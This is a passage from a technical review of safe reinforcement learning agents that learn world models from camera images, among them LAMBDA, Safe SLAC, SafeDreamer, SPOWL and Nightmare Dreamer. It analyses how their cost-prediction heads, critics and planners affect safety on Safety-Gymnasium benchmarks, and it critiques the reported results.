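As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on SG6, a set of six Safety Gym tasks that covers every robot and every type of task. LAMBDA received only 64 × 64 pixel images from the robot's point of view. Training lasted 1 million steps on the two Point goal tasks and the Car task, and 2 million on the others. The table gives the final results from five random seeds.

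| Task | Reward return | Cost return (budget 25) | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA stayed within budget on all six tasks. The three comparison agents, which have no world model, were constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update, and the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, each with a Lagrange multiplier added. CPO exceeded the budget on all six tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian on three (once only slightly), and PPO-Lagrangian on two.

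LAMBDA also had the highest average reward, at 1.53 times that of unconstrained PPO, compared with 0.70 for CPO and 0.11 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But this average depends heavily on DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA scored 5.4 times as much as unconstrained PPO. PPO's return there works out to only about 1.1, so it had probably not learned to walk properly yet. Ray and colleagues trained their Doggo agents for 100 million steps. Without DoggoGoal1, the averages are 0.75 for LAMBDA, 0.98 for CPO and 0.38 for TRPO-Lagrangian. LAMBDA's average is still about twice that of TRPO-Lagrangian, the better of the two agents that stayed close to the budget.

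The results during training are weaker. LAMBDA's average cost rate was 0.036, which is 44% above the 0.025 that would match the budget, and it was below 0.025 only on PointPush1. On PointGoal1 the agent took about 34,000 unsafe steps before reaching its final policy. The two Lagrangian agents had slightly lower cost rates over the same number of steps, so the world model did not make exploration safer. Both λ and μ start very close to zero in LAMBDA, so early policies nearly ignore cost, which probably explains part of the overrun. As and colleagues call safety during learning an open question.

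In PointPush1, the box that the robot pushes hides the goal, so the latent state lacks information about the goal. LAMBDA never learned this task until As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

They also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

- Without the cost penalty, the agent earned about the same reward on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1. On these tasks LAMBDA's safety cost it little.
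- With a planner in place of the trained policy, the agent did much worse, even though the world model was the same. The planner had no critics and so looked only a few steps ahead. When the goal was out of view it failed to find it, while LAMBDA's policy turned around until the goal appeared.
- With the average of five sampled models in place of the highest estimates, the agent was less safe and earned less, and it failed on PointButton1.

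The last comparison supports using model uncertainty, but it changes the reward and cost estimates together, so it cannot separate the effect of pessimism about cost from that of optimism about reward. Testing an agent with pessimistic cost estimates and average reward estimates would have helped to separate them.

### Safe SLAC, which does not imagine

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler agent called Safe SLAC. Its latent model also predicts the cost of each step, but the agent never generates imagined rollouts. It infers latent states from recorded images and trains its critics and policy on those states, using the recorded costs. Predicting cost only helps keep safety information in the latent state, and the policy never uses the predictions.

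Hogewind and colleagues first tried to set λ from the estimates of their cost critic (which they, too, call a safety critic). These estimates were so biased that the agent could not learn safe policies, and standard corrections did not help. They then updated λ from the real cost of each training episode, which worked. They still used the same critic's gradient to train the policy, and it was accurate enough for that purpose.

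On SG6, Safe SLAC stayed within budget on nearly all tasks and earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, it needed about 40% more samples to match LAMBDA, then kept improving. Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA's pessimism leaves part of its budget unused, which is consistent with LAMBDA's cost of 9.1 on PointGoal2. These comparisons use LAMBDA's published scores, and Safe SLAC had only three random seeds per task. Safe SLAC took about 10 hours to train for 1 million steps, compared with 13 hours for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

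### What an episode's cost reveals about the predictor

All three measures count events in the simulator and do not compare them with predictions. How much we can infer about the head from a low cost return depends on how the agent uses the head.

The evidence is stronger for LAMBDA because its multiplier depends on predicted cost. If the highest of the five estimates had been only half the true cost, λ would have stopped rising at a true cost of about 50. The actual costs were between 9 and 23, so the highest estimate was probably not far below the true cost for the final policies. This is weak evidence that individual predictions were accurate, because a head in a button task could miss every collision with a gremlin, overestimate the risk of hazards, and still get the total right.

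For an agent like Safe SLAC, the cost return is an even weaker measure of the cost critic's accuracy. If the critic outputs exactly half the true cost everywhere, the multiplier, which depends on real episodes, rises until it is twice as large as it would be with a perfect critic. The product of multiplier and predicted cost is then the same, and so is the policy.

A robot can also have a low cost because it does very little. On the Doggo tasks, Ray and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian agent had almost no excess cost and an average return of zero.

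An agent can also exceed its budget when its cost information is good. The comparison agents in Safety Gym learn from recorded costs rather than a cost head's predictions, but CPO still broke the budget on virtually every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in the algorithm. Ji and colleagues found that two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian finished at 0.77 and 1.50 times the budget on PointGoal1. Safe SLAC went slightly over budget on DoggoGoal1 until Hogewind and colleagues tripled the learning rate of λ, which lowered both its cost and its reward.

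The constraint can also be too loose if the budget and the predicted cost are on different scales. LAMBDA repeats each action for two steps and discounts future costs by 0.995 per decision, so a policy that incurs a cost of 25 spread evenly over an episode has a discounted total of about 10. Comparing this total directly with a budget of 25 would allow about two and a half times the intended cost, even with a perfect critic.

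On CarGoal1, LAMBDA's final policy had about 23 unsafe steps per episode. The cost-prediction head may have flagged those steps and the policy may have taken them anyway for the reward, or the head may have classified all 23 as safe. The score would be the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues later gave SafeDreamer a budget of only 2, which leaves much less room for undetected violations.

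## Benchmark tests of SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer's budget of 2 allows unsafe events on 0.2% of the steps in an episode, compared with 2.5% under LAMBDA's budget of 25. Huang and colleagues wanted a final policy that almost never incurs a cost. They started from DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on trajectories predicted by that model, and added a cost head and a cost critic.

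### What the world model learns from

For every recorded step, the world model minimises

loss = 0.1 × KL(z ‖ fixed ẑ) + 0.5 × KL(fixed z ‖ ẑ) − ln p(image) − ln p(reward) − ln p(cost)

Here z is the part of the latent state that the encoder computes from the current image, and ẑ is the model's prediction of it from earlier steps. "Fixed" means the term does not adjust that quantity. The term with weight 0.5 trains the prediction to match the encoder, and the term with weight 0.1 pulls the encoder towards the prediction. The second weight is smaller because an encoder that adapted too readily could make the future easy to predict by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, such as a moving gremlin.

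The image, reward and cost terms all have a weight of 1, but a 64 × 64 image with three colour channels contains 12,288 numbers, while the cost signal is a single number. The images therefore probably determine most of what the latent state contains, and the cost head has to predict cost from that state.

Each update uses 64 sequences of 16 steps, or 1,024 steps in total. If the agent is unsafe on 0.2% of steps, only about two of those 1,024 are unsafe, which is why Huang and colleagues give such steps extra weight in the cost term. The extra weight makes the head overstate the risk, just as rebalanced training data does. If the true probability of harm is p and unsafe steps count w times, the output that minimises the loss is

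w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

With w = 10 and p = 0.001, the head outputs about 0.01, ten times the real risk.

### How the cost critic looks past the rollout

The cost head can only score the 15 steps of an imagined rollout, so the critic has to account for the time after that. It learns from a target called the λ-return. (This λ is a mixing parameter, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) For an imagined state s at step t,

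target(t) = c(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × V(t+1) + λ × target(t+1)]

where c is the cost head's prediction and V is the critic's own estimate. At the last imagined state, the target is just V. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.997, each step puts 5% of the weight on the critic's estimate for the next state and 95% on continuing along the rollout.

Suppose the head predicts a collision with a cost of 1 at the tenth imagined state. If the critic is accurate, the target at the starting state is 0.97. Even if the critic outputs 0 everywhere, the target is 0.61, so it still includes most of the predicted cost. A collision 20 steps away lies beyond the rollout, so the target then depends entirely on the critic.

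Errors in the head also build up in the critic, as in the simulation lemma. If the head's output is 0.002 too high at every step, it adds only about 0.02 to the target within one rollout, but about 0.67 once the critic has trained on its own estimates for long enough.

Most cost totals are zero and a few are large, which makes them hard for a network to learn. SafeDreamer handles this the way DreamerV3 handles rewards. It compresses each target x to ln(1 + x), trains the critic to output probabilities over a grid of compressed values, takes the probability-weighted average of the grid, and converts the result back to the original scale. This makes training more stable, but averaging on a logarithmic scale gives too low an estimate whenever outcomes vary. If the total cost from some state is 0 in 90% of possible futures and 20 in the other 10%, the expected cost is 2.0, but the compressed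 average is 0.1 × ln 21 = 0.30, which converts back to 0.36. A critic that fitted these targets perfectly would underestimate the expected cost by more than a factor of five. The real bias is probably smaller, because the targets partly consist of the critic's own estimates and so vary less than actual totals, but it still makes states look safer than they are.

### One decision by the planner

SafeDreamer's planner uses the constrained cross-entropy method, which Wen and Topcu published in 2018. The method draws random action sequences, keeps the best ones, and then draws new sequences that resemble them. For each decision, the planner works as follows:

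1. It encodes the latest image into a latent state.
2. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 25 more from a policy that trains on reward alone.
3. The world model imagines the result of all 525 sequences, and the cost head scores every imagined state.
4. The planner adds up the predicted cost of each sequence and scales it up to the length of an episode. Sequences that come out under the budget form the safe set.
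5. If the safe set is large enough, the planner ranks its members by predicted reward. If it is too small, the planner ranks all 525 sequences by predicted cost, lowest first, and disregards reward.
6. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the top-ranked sequences and draws the next 500 from that distribution.
7. After six rounds, it draws one sequence from the final distribution and carries out its first action.

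A single decision takes 525 × 15 × 6 = 47,250 imagined steps.

Step 5 lets the search recover from a bad start. If hazards surround the robot and nearly every random sequence hits one, the planner first searches for less dangerous sequences, then switches to maximizing reward once it has found enough safe ones.

Steps 6 and 7 can fail when the best sequences split into two groups. Suppose there is a pillar straight ahead, and half of the best sequences steer left at −0.8 while the other half steer right at +0.8. The next distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so 38% of its draws fall between −0.4 and +0.4, almost straight at the pillar. Later rounds normally settle on one side because the cost head rejects sequences that go through the middle. But the planner never scores the final sequence it draws, so if the search has not settled by then, the robot can carry out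 an action that the cost head would have rejected.

### Why the budget is 2 and not 0

A sequence enters the safe set if

(predicted cost of the plan / 15) × 1,000 < 2

so its total predicted cost has to stay below 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03. (Huang and colleagues also discount the sum, but over 15 steps this changes it by only about 2%.) That is an average of 0.002 per step. A 4% chance of a collision at a single step is enough to reject the whole plan.

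With such a strict limit, a dangerous plan can pass only if the head predicts a cost near zero at every dangerous step, since even an uncertain output such as 0.1 rules the plan out. But the limit is within the range of ordinary prediction error. If the head outputs an expected cost and gives 0.003 for perfectly safe states, every plan has a predicted cost of at least 0.045 and the safe set is always empty. The planner then chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost at every decision, regardless of reward. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot starts each episode away from all obstacles, so it can often achieve the lowest cost by staying where it is.

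The extra weight on unsafe steps makes this more likely. With w = 10, the head outputs 0.003 for a state whose real risk is 0.0003.

A lower budget tightens the limit further. At a budget of 1, a plan passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.015, and at 0 no plan can pass, because its cost would have to be below zero. Huang and colleagues set the budget at 2 because every variant of SafeDreamer converged to nearly zero cost at that value, while at 1 or below the variants that use the planner had trouble converging in the time available. The variant without a planner, which has no pass-or-fail test, did converge with a budget of 0 on some tasks, but it needed much longer. This fits the idea that small prediction errors were emptying the safe set, which would make the budget of 2 mostly a tolerance for prediction error, although the same pattern could have other causes.

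SafeDreamer holds each action for four simulator steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps has 250 decisions and a plan of 15 decisions covers 60 steps. This complicates the calculation because Huang and colleagues do not specify whether the episode length in the formula is 1,000 or 250. If the head predicts the summed cost of all four simulator steps, the matching length is 250 and the limit for a plan is 0.12. Using 1,000 would keep the limit at 0.03, and the planner would in effect enforce a budget of 0.5. Even the looser limit allows an average cost of only 0.008 per imagined step.

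OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, contains a planner with a similar rule. The planner multiplies predicted cost by 1,000 and divides by the planning horizon, and it ranks plans by lowest cost when too few meet the limit. Another agent in the library logs how many plans are feasible. If that number stays at zero while the robot is in open space, the cost predictions or the limit must be wrong.

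### Three ways to use one cost head

Huang and colleagues tested three variants of SafeDreamer. All of them have the same world model and cost head.

| Variant | How it chooses an action | Where the cost estimate comes from | What updates the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP (planner) | Search at every decision, ranking safe plans by reward | Cost head only | No multiplier |
| OSRP-Lag (planner with multiplier) | The same search, ranking safe plans by reward minus weighted cost | Cost head for the safe set, head and critic for the ranking | Recorded cost of real episodes |
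| BSRP-Lag (trained safe policy) | One pass through a policy network | Cost head and critic, in imagined rollouts during training | Predicted cost |

OSRP stands for online safety-reward planning and BSRP for background safety-reward planning.

OSRP never uses the cost critic to choose an action, so it cannot account for hazards more than 15 decisions ahead. Huang and colleagues added the multiplier for this reason. OSRP-Lag gives a lower rank to a plan that looks safe for those 15 decisions but ends heading towards a cluster of obstacles, if the critic predicts the danger.

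A PID controller sets the multiplier in OSRP-Lag based on how far the last episode exceeded the budget, how much cost has built up over earlier episodes, and whether cost has just risen. Because the multiplier responds to real cost, it can compensate for a critic whose predictions are consistently too low, as in Safe SLAC. But the multiplier cannot go above 0.75, so one unit of predicted cost can never outweigh more than 0.75 units of reward in the ranking.

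BSRP-Lag works much like LAMBDA, with the same augmented Lagrangian and the same vulnerability to underestimated cost.

Huang and colleagues report that OSRP-Lag had a cost rate 33.3% below that of OSRP and 30.4% below that of BSRP-Lag. It was thus the safest of the three during training, where LAMBDA had done poorly. The trained policy needs far less computation to make decisions, and Huang and colleagues used it for all their experiments outside Safety-Gymnasium.

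Huang and colleagues advise retuning the multiplier's starting value and the controller's three coefficients for new tasks. *Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* (2026) aims to avoid such tuning by replacing hand-tuned cost weights with a score learned by comparing pairs of long-run outcomes.

### Results on five camera tasks

The main experiment used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1. Huang and colleagues trained each agent five times on every task, with 64 × 64 pixel images as input. SafeDreamer and the other model-based agents trained for 1 or 2 million steps, depending on the task, while the model-free agents trained for 8 million. The final scores are averages over ten episodes without further learning.

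SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and had 94.3% less cost. An earlier version of the paper, which used a simulated racing car instead of the Car robot, reported a reduction of 90.5%. In that version, SafeDreamer also earned 2.3 times the reward of PPO-Lagrangian with 89.9% less cost. The model-free agents had the same cost budget of 2 but failed to meet it. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which has no cost signal.

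These are large improvements, and they show that an agent can learn to solve the tasks from camera images alone with almost no unsafe steps. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better cost predictions. The costs of LAMBDA and Safe SLAC plateaued, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate world models. But SafeDreamer differs from LAMBDA in several ways, including a newer base agent, different critics and, in two variants, a planner, so comparing final scores cannot separate their effects.

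The camera setup also made the tasks easier than they were in Safety Gym. Huang and colleagues gave the agents a rear view as well as a front view, to provide more information to planning agents. They used identical settings in all experiments, so this does not favour SafeDreamer over the other agents. But with a rear camera, fewer obstacles disappear from sight when the robot turns, so the latent state needs to store less information. The low costs are therefore weaker evidence that the latent state keeps track of hidden hazards.

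### A planner with a perfect simulator

One comparison agent ran the constrained cross-entropy method inside the actual simulator, with 150 sequences of 15 steps and six rounds. The simulator returned the true next state and cost, which no real robot has access to, so this agent was equivalent to a planner with a perfect world model and cost head. It had no cost critic.

On PointGoal1, the version of SafeDreamer without a critic reached nearly zero cost with a high reward. CPO's reward was low throughout, and it became less effective at reducing cost over time, while PPO-Lagrangian lost reward as its cost fell. SafeDreamer without a critic struggled to stay safe on PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, and on PointButton1, which has moving obstacles called gremlins. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the short planning horizon and the missing critic. A plan can avoid collisions for 15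 steps and still end where the next one is unavoidable, for example with the robot 0.4 metres from a pillar when it needs 0.5 metres to stop.

This result shows that accurately predicting each step's cost is not enough, because the agent also has to know which states lead to costs later. Plain OSRP doesn't use the cost critic either, and its cost rate is higher than OSRP-Lag's, which supports the same conclusion. The evidence would be clearer if the simulator-based planner had searched as widely as SafeDreamer. It considered 150 sequences per round because the simulator is slow, so some of its failures among crowded obstacles may have come from not finding a safe plan that existed.

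### Driving and racing simulators

Most safe reinforcement learning research uses Safety-Gymnasium for its tests, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag in three other simulators.

| Simulator | Unsafe event | Agent | Task result | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Collision or leaving the road | SafeDreamer | 100% arrival | 2.2 |
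| MetaDrive | Collision or leaving the road | PPO with shaped reward | 72% arrival | 14.1 |
| Car-Racing | Any wheel skids | SafeDreamer | Return of 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | Any wheel skids | DreamerV3 | Return of 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting a barrier or fence | SafeDreamer | Return of 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting a barrier or fence | DreamerV3 | Return of 32.2 | 56.36 |

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car had to reach a destination among other vehicles. After 4 million training steps it had learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense and to continue once the road cleared. It arrived in all ten test runs, but its average cost of 2.2 means it spent about two steps per trip colliding or driving off the road. With only ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues trained and tested the car on the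 same road and randomised only the positions of the other vehicles, so the result is little evidence of how it would drive on unfamiliar roads.

Car-Racing shows the track from above and generates a new one for each episode. SafeDreamer almost eliminated skidding within 200,000 steps and lost only 1.5% of the return. Skidding depends mainly on the car's own speed and steering, so it is probably easier to predict than another vehicle's path. In FormulaOne, the car starts from one of seven checkpoints on a track, and driving safely reduced the return by about a fifth.

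In the two racing simulators, the comparison agent ignored cost. The results therefore show that the cost signal substantially changed the policy, but not whether SafeDreamer is safer than another agent that also tries to avoid cost.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies the same base agent, DreamerV3, to driving. It trains a policy inside a world model that predicts safety information along with future states. Training on recorded data avoids crashes during the process.

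### What the ablations imply about the head

Huang and colleagues ran ablation studies, removing or changing parts of SafeDreamer to see the effect on its cost. These studies come closest to examining the cost head itself.

Removing the image reconstruction term from the loss had the clearest effect. On PointGoal1, the reward rose more slowly and the cost failed to fall. Cost labels alone are apparently too rare to teach the encoder what a hazard looks like, so the cost head depends on information that the latent state keeps to reconstruct the image. This is a concern for hazards that take up few pixels, because omitting them adds little to the reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues suggest that more precise reconstruction may make the cost head more accurate, but the experiment doesn't establish this directly, since removing the term damaged the whole agent, including its ability to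 earn reward.

On PointGoal2, enlarging the part of the latent state that the encoder computes from each image lowered the cost further. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that perception limits the cost predictions in crowded scenes. This is plausible, because a small latent state must omit some details, and PointGoal2 has more obstacles to represent.

Huang and colleagues tested different unsafe-step weights on PointGoal1 for 1 million steps and PointGoal2 for 2 million. Higher weights tended to reduce the cost faster, which they attribute to the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps. Another possible explanation is that a higher weight inflates every cost prediction and so makes the agent more cautious. In that case, a lower cost budget would have much the same effect, whereas a weight that helped the head tell safe states from unsafe ones would give the agent better warnings.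 Measuring how often the head misses unsafe states and raises false alarms at different weights would show which explanation is right.

In BSRP-Lag runs of 8 million steps on PointGoal1 and 4 million on PointGoal2, lowering the cost budget reduced both cost and reward. BSRP-Lag adjusts its multiplier according to predicted cost. Real cost fell when the limit on predicted cost fell, so real and predicted cost must be related on average. This is mild evidence for the cost head, but, like LAMBDA's cost totals, it does not show that individual predictions are accurate.

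### The missing accuracy measurement

Huang and colleagues do not report the cost head's accuracy. They give no count of unsafe states predicted as safe or of false alarms, and no comparison of predicted and recorded cost. Every conclusion about the head comes from the agent's episode scores.

In the low-dimensional tasks, the agent receives sensor readings instead of images, and SafeDreamer calculates cost from the readings that its world model reconstructs, without a learned cost head. It also did well on these tasks, and its reward kept improving while its cost fell, whereas the reward of MBPPO-Lagrangian, a model-based agent that learns an ensemble of dynamics models, stopped rising once its cost began to fall. SafeDreamer's success here depends on how well its world model predicts the readings, so it isn't evidence that a network recognises harm from a latent state.

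Huang and colleagues examined the world model's predictions visually by giving it 25 frames and a list of actions and having it generate the next 45 steps, three times the planning horizon. The generated images look convincing, and obstacles come closer as the robot approaches them. In one example from PointPush2, crates appear that were not visible in the earlier frames, which Huang and colleagues cite as a sign of the model's predictive ability. However, the layout changes in every episode, so the model can't determine the position of an unseen crate. It may have inferred the crates from a partial view, or it may have filled the scene with typical objects. In the second case, the cost head would flag collisions with nonexistent crates and miss collisions with real ones.

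The cost head's predictions could be checked directly with little effort, because Huang and colleagues have released more than 80 trained checkpoints covering 20 tasks. Anyone could run one of them, record the head's output at every step and for every imagined plan, and compare it with the cost the simulator returns. Checking the imagined plans requires simulating actions the agent did not choose. One would copy the simulator's state at a decision, carry out a sample of the 525 candidate sequences from that state, and count how many of those in the safe set end in a collision. Doing this separately for the highest-ranked plans would show whether the search favours plans that the head wrongly predicts to be safe.

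## Benchmark tests of agents that switch policies or reject plans

A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on cost gradually, over many training updates. An agent can also respond to a predicted cost immediately by discarding a plan or switching to a more cautious policy. SafeDreamer's planner, for example, discards plans whose summed cost predictions exceed a scaled budget. With such rules, a single wrong prediction can lead to a dangerous action.

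### Rejecting a plan on its worst prediction

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, trained an ensemble of four or five neural networks to predict the next state and a separate classifier, made of 400 small decision trees, to label each predicted state safe or unsafe. They chose decision trees because unsafe states were scarce and, like Lipton and colleagues, stored safe and unsafe states separately.

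For a plan of eight actions, the planner computes

cost of plan = m₁ + 0.4 × m₂ + 0.4² × m₃ + … + 0.4⁷ × m₈

where m is 1 if any network in the ensemble predicts a state that the classifier labels a violation at that step, and 0 otherwise. The planner discards every plan with a cost above zero and ranks the rest by predicted reward, averaged over the networks. It otherwise searches much as SafeDreamer's planner does, with 500 plans per round, the best 12 shaping the next round, and at most eight rounds.

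Taking the worst prediction reduces missed collisions but increases false alarms. Suppose each of four networks misses 20% of collisions and wrongly predicts one for 5% of safe plans. If their errors were independent, all four would miss only 0.16% of collisions, but at least one would raise a false alarm for about 19% of safe plans. Taking the worst prediction protects only against errors in the predicted movement, because all the networks share one classifier. If it fails to recognise a hazard, it judges every network's path through that hazard safe.

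If all 500 plans contain a predicted violation, the planner keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. The factor of 0.4 then favours plans that delay the violation. A plan with a violation only at the first step has a cost of 1, while a plan with violations at all seven later steps has a cost of 0.67. This makes sense if the robot can avoid the later violations by replanning at the next step, but the planner does not check whether it can.

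Liu and colleagues compared this rule with two planners that used the same predictors but subtracted a large penalty from the reward for each predicted violation. One used the same iterative search, and the other drew 5,000 random plans once. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps on Safety Gym's goal tasks, averaged over three random seeds.

| Task | Rejection | Penalty, iterative search | Penalty, random search |
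|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The planners used the same predictors, so these differences come from the planning rule. Liu and colleagues attribute them to how the planners choose plans near a hazard, where few plans are safe. If only four of the 500 plans are safe, the penalty planner fills its 12 places with those four and eight unsafe ones, which shifts the next round of plans towards the hazard. The rejection planner uses only the four safe plans.

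Rejection earned slightly less reward. Liu and colleagues did not test using the average prediction instead of the worst one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pessimism. They also gave the agent the relative positions of nearby objects, which makes collisions much easier to recognise than from camera images.

On PointGoal1, the agent learned in about 10,000 steps, including 5,000 random ones, while a model-free agent with a Lagrange multiplier needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues describe this as 40 times more efficient, but by their figures it is 400 times.

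### Comparing the plan with a safe policy

A fixed limit on predicted cost is hard to choose, so SPOWL, the agent in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, uses a comparison instead. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov first train a policy with an augmented Lagrangian, much as LAMBDA does. At each decision, SPOWL then uses its world model to simulate three steps of plans proposed by that policy and of plans drawn at random. A plan's predicted cost is the sum of its three step costs plus the average of several cost critics' estimates for all later steps. Each step cost is the highest output of an ensemble of cost heads.

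SPOWL keeps a plan if

predicted reward ≥ average predicted reward of the policy's plans, and

predicted cost ≤ average predicted cost of the policy's plans

If the policy's plans average a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.8, a plan with reward 6 and cost 0.7 passes, while one with reward 9 and cost 0.9 fails. If no plan passes, the search continues from the policy's plans. At the end, the critics estimate the reward and cost of both the chosen plan's first action and the policy's action. The robot takes the planned action only if its predicted reward is at least as high and its predicted cost is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy.

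This comparison is less sensitive to some errors than a fixed budget. If the predictors underestimate every cost by half, both sides of the comparison halve and the decision stays the same, whereas a fixed budget becomes twice as loose. But the critics learn mainly from the policy's actions, so they are probably less accurate for unusual planned actions, and the search can still favour plans whose cost they underestimate. The rule also sets no absolute limit, so if the policy's own plans have an average predicted cost of 6, a plan with a predicted cost of 5.9 passes.

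Experiments with fixed limits on predicted cost showed why SPOWL's designers avoided them. When the predicted cost included the critics' estimates, it was high at first because the policy was still unsafe. Nearly every plan exceeded the limit, so the agent explored little, and its reward rose only after the estimates fell below the limit. Higher limits allowed learning but caused many more violations. When the predicted cost covered only the three imagined steps, the agent learned faster, partly because its early predictions were too optimistic, which the designers attribute to the scarcity of unsafe steps in the data. The agent then needed a very small limit to stay safe, since a limit of 1 over three steps would allow about 70 violations in 200 steps, but the small limit greatly reduced its reward.

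### What SPOWL's results show about its predictors

The results below come from Safety-Gymnasium after 5 million steps. The agents receive readings from body sensors and lidar, which measures distances to nearby objects. Each cell gives reward and then cost per episode. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, which ignores cost.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
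| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SPOWL earned far more reward than SafeDreamer on every task. SafeDreamer had the lower cost on five of the seven tasks, but on three of those its reward was close to zero. On AntGoal1 it could not start collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the ant's episodes can end sooner. Its cost of 0 there is not evidence of safe behaviour. The published table gives a spread for each score but not the number of runs.

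SPOWL was much less safe during training. On PointGoal1, its average cost rate over training was 0.0133, about nine times that of its final policy, and it took about 66,000 unsafe steps in total. This fits the rule, since the planner only has to meet a loose standard while the policy is still unsafe.

Lowering a model-free agent's budget did not make it similarly safe. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a budget of 2 exceeded that budget on five of the seven tasks. On the other two, it earned no reward (DoggoGoal1) or almost none (AntGoal1).

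Unlike most benchmark studies, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* includes tests that change the cost predictor itself. Its cost critics learn from targets that combine several critics' predictions. Averaging the predictions worked best. Taking the lowest made the critics underestimate cost and led to dangerous violations, while taking the highest made them overestimate cost and worsened the results. Training the policy against the highest prediction reduced violations overall, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it lowered reward without making the agent safer. Several critics did better than one, but very large ensembles brought no further improvement. These tests show that bias in the cost critic affects how safely the agent behaves, but they do not measure how often its warnings are right.

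Another test added a network that reconstructs the sensor readings from the latent state. Safety did not improve, and reward fell significantly. In SafeDreamer, by contrast, removing image reconstruction kept the cost from falling. The inputs probably explain part of the difference. Lidar readings already give the distance to each type of object, while an encoder for camera images has to learn to recognize hazards.

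SPOWL chose the planned action more than 60% of the time. Planning alone worked well for the simple Point robot on PointGoal1 but caused more violations during training. On PointPush1, planning helped the robot avoid putting the box where it would cause problems. On DoggoGoal1, where the robot must coordinate four legs, the policy alone learned faster than planning alone.

### Handing control to a safety policy

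Oseni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nightmare Dreamer*, trained two policies in the same world model. The control policy maximises reward and ignores cost, while the safe policy minimises predicted cost and imitates the control policy where it can. At every step, the agent imagines what would happen if the control policy kept driving, and adds up the predicted costs:

C = cost now + cost at step 1 + … + cost at step H

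The safe policy chooses the next action if C exceeds a limit b, and the control policy chooses it otherwise. Training the safe policy still involves a Lagrange multiplier, but the multiplier does not determine which policy acts.

This rule has the advantage of evaluating only one course of action, whereas a search through 500 candidate plans can select one because the cost head underestimates its danger. The control policy also trains on reward alone, so training does not push it towards states where the cost head underestimates danger, but the safe policy trains against predicted cost and can learn to rely on the cost head's mistakes.

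The rule has two weaknesses. The imagined rollout follows only the control policy, so the agent never checks whether the safe policy could still avoid the danger. In the earlier example of the robot and the pillar, a switch at 0.4 metres would come too late, because braking takes half a metre. The agent also imagines only one future at each step. If the probability of a violation under the world model is 30%, about 70% of single rollouts will not contain one, although the agent may still detect the danger at the next step.

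Oseni and colleagues call b the safety budget but do not give its value. If b were an episode's budget of 25, a 15-step rollout with a cost of at most 1 per step could never exceed it, and the safe policy would never take over. Therefore, b has to be scaled to the rollout, as in SafeDreamer's planner.

Oseni and colleagues tested the agent with the Point and Car robots on Circle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the robot moves in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a boundary. The agent learned from camera images, stayed below the cost budget and reached nearly zero cost. It also learned faster than the model-free baselines. The researchers claim an efficiency gain of almost 20 times, but they compared 1 million steps with 10 million, which is a ratio of 10.

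This is limited evidence for the switching rule. Oseni and colleagues did not compare their agent with any other that has a world model, report the number of runs, or test the agent without switching. The boundary also stays in the same place, so predicting a violation mostly means predicting the robot's own movement. A gremlin that moves on its own would be a harder test.

### Moving a trained agent to new hazards

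The agents above learn from their own violations in a simulator. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) first trained a world model with a cost head on recorded data, then let the agent continue learning in the environment. They built on SafeDreamer and used 600 recorded runs, a third each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy.

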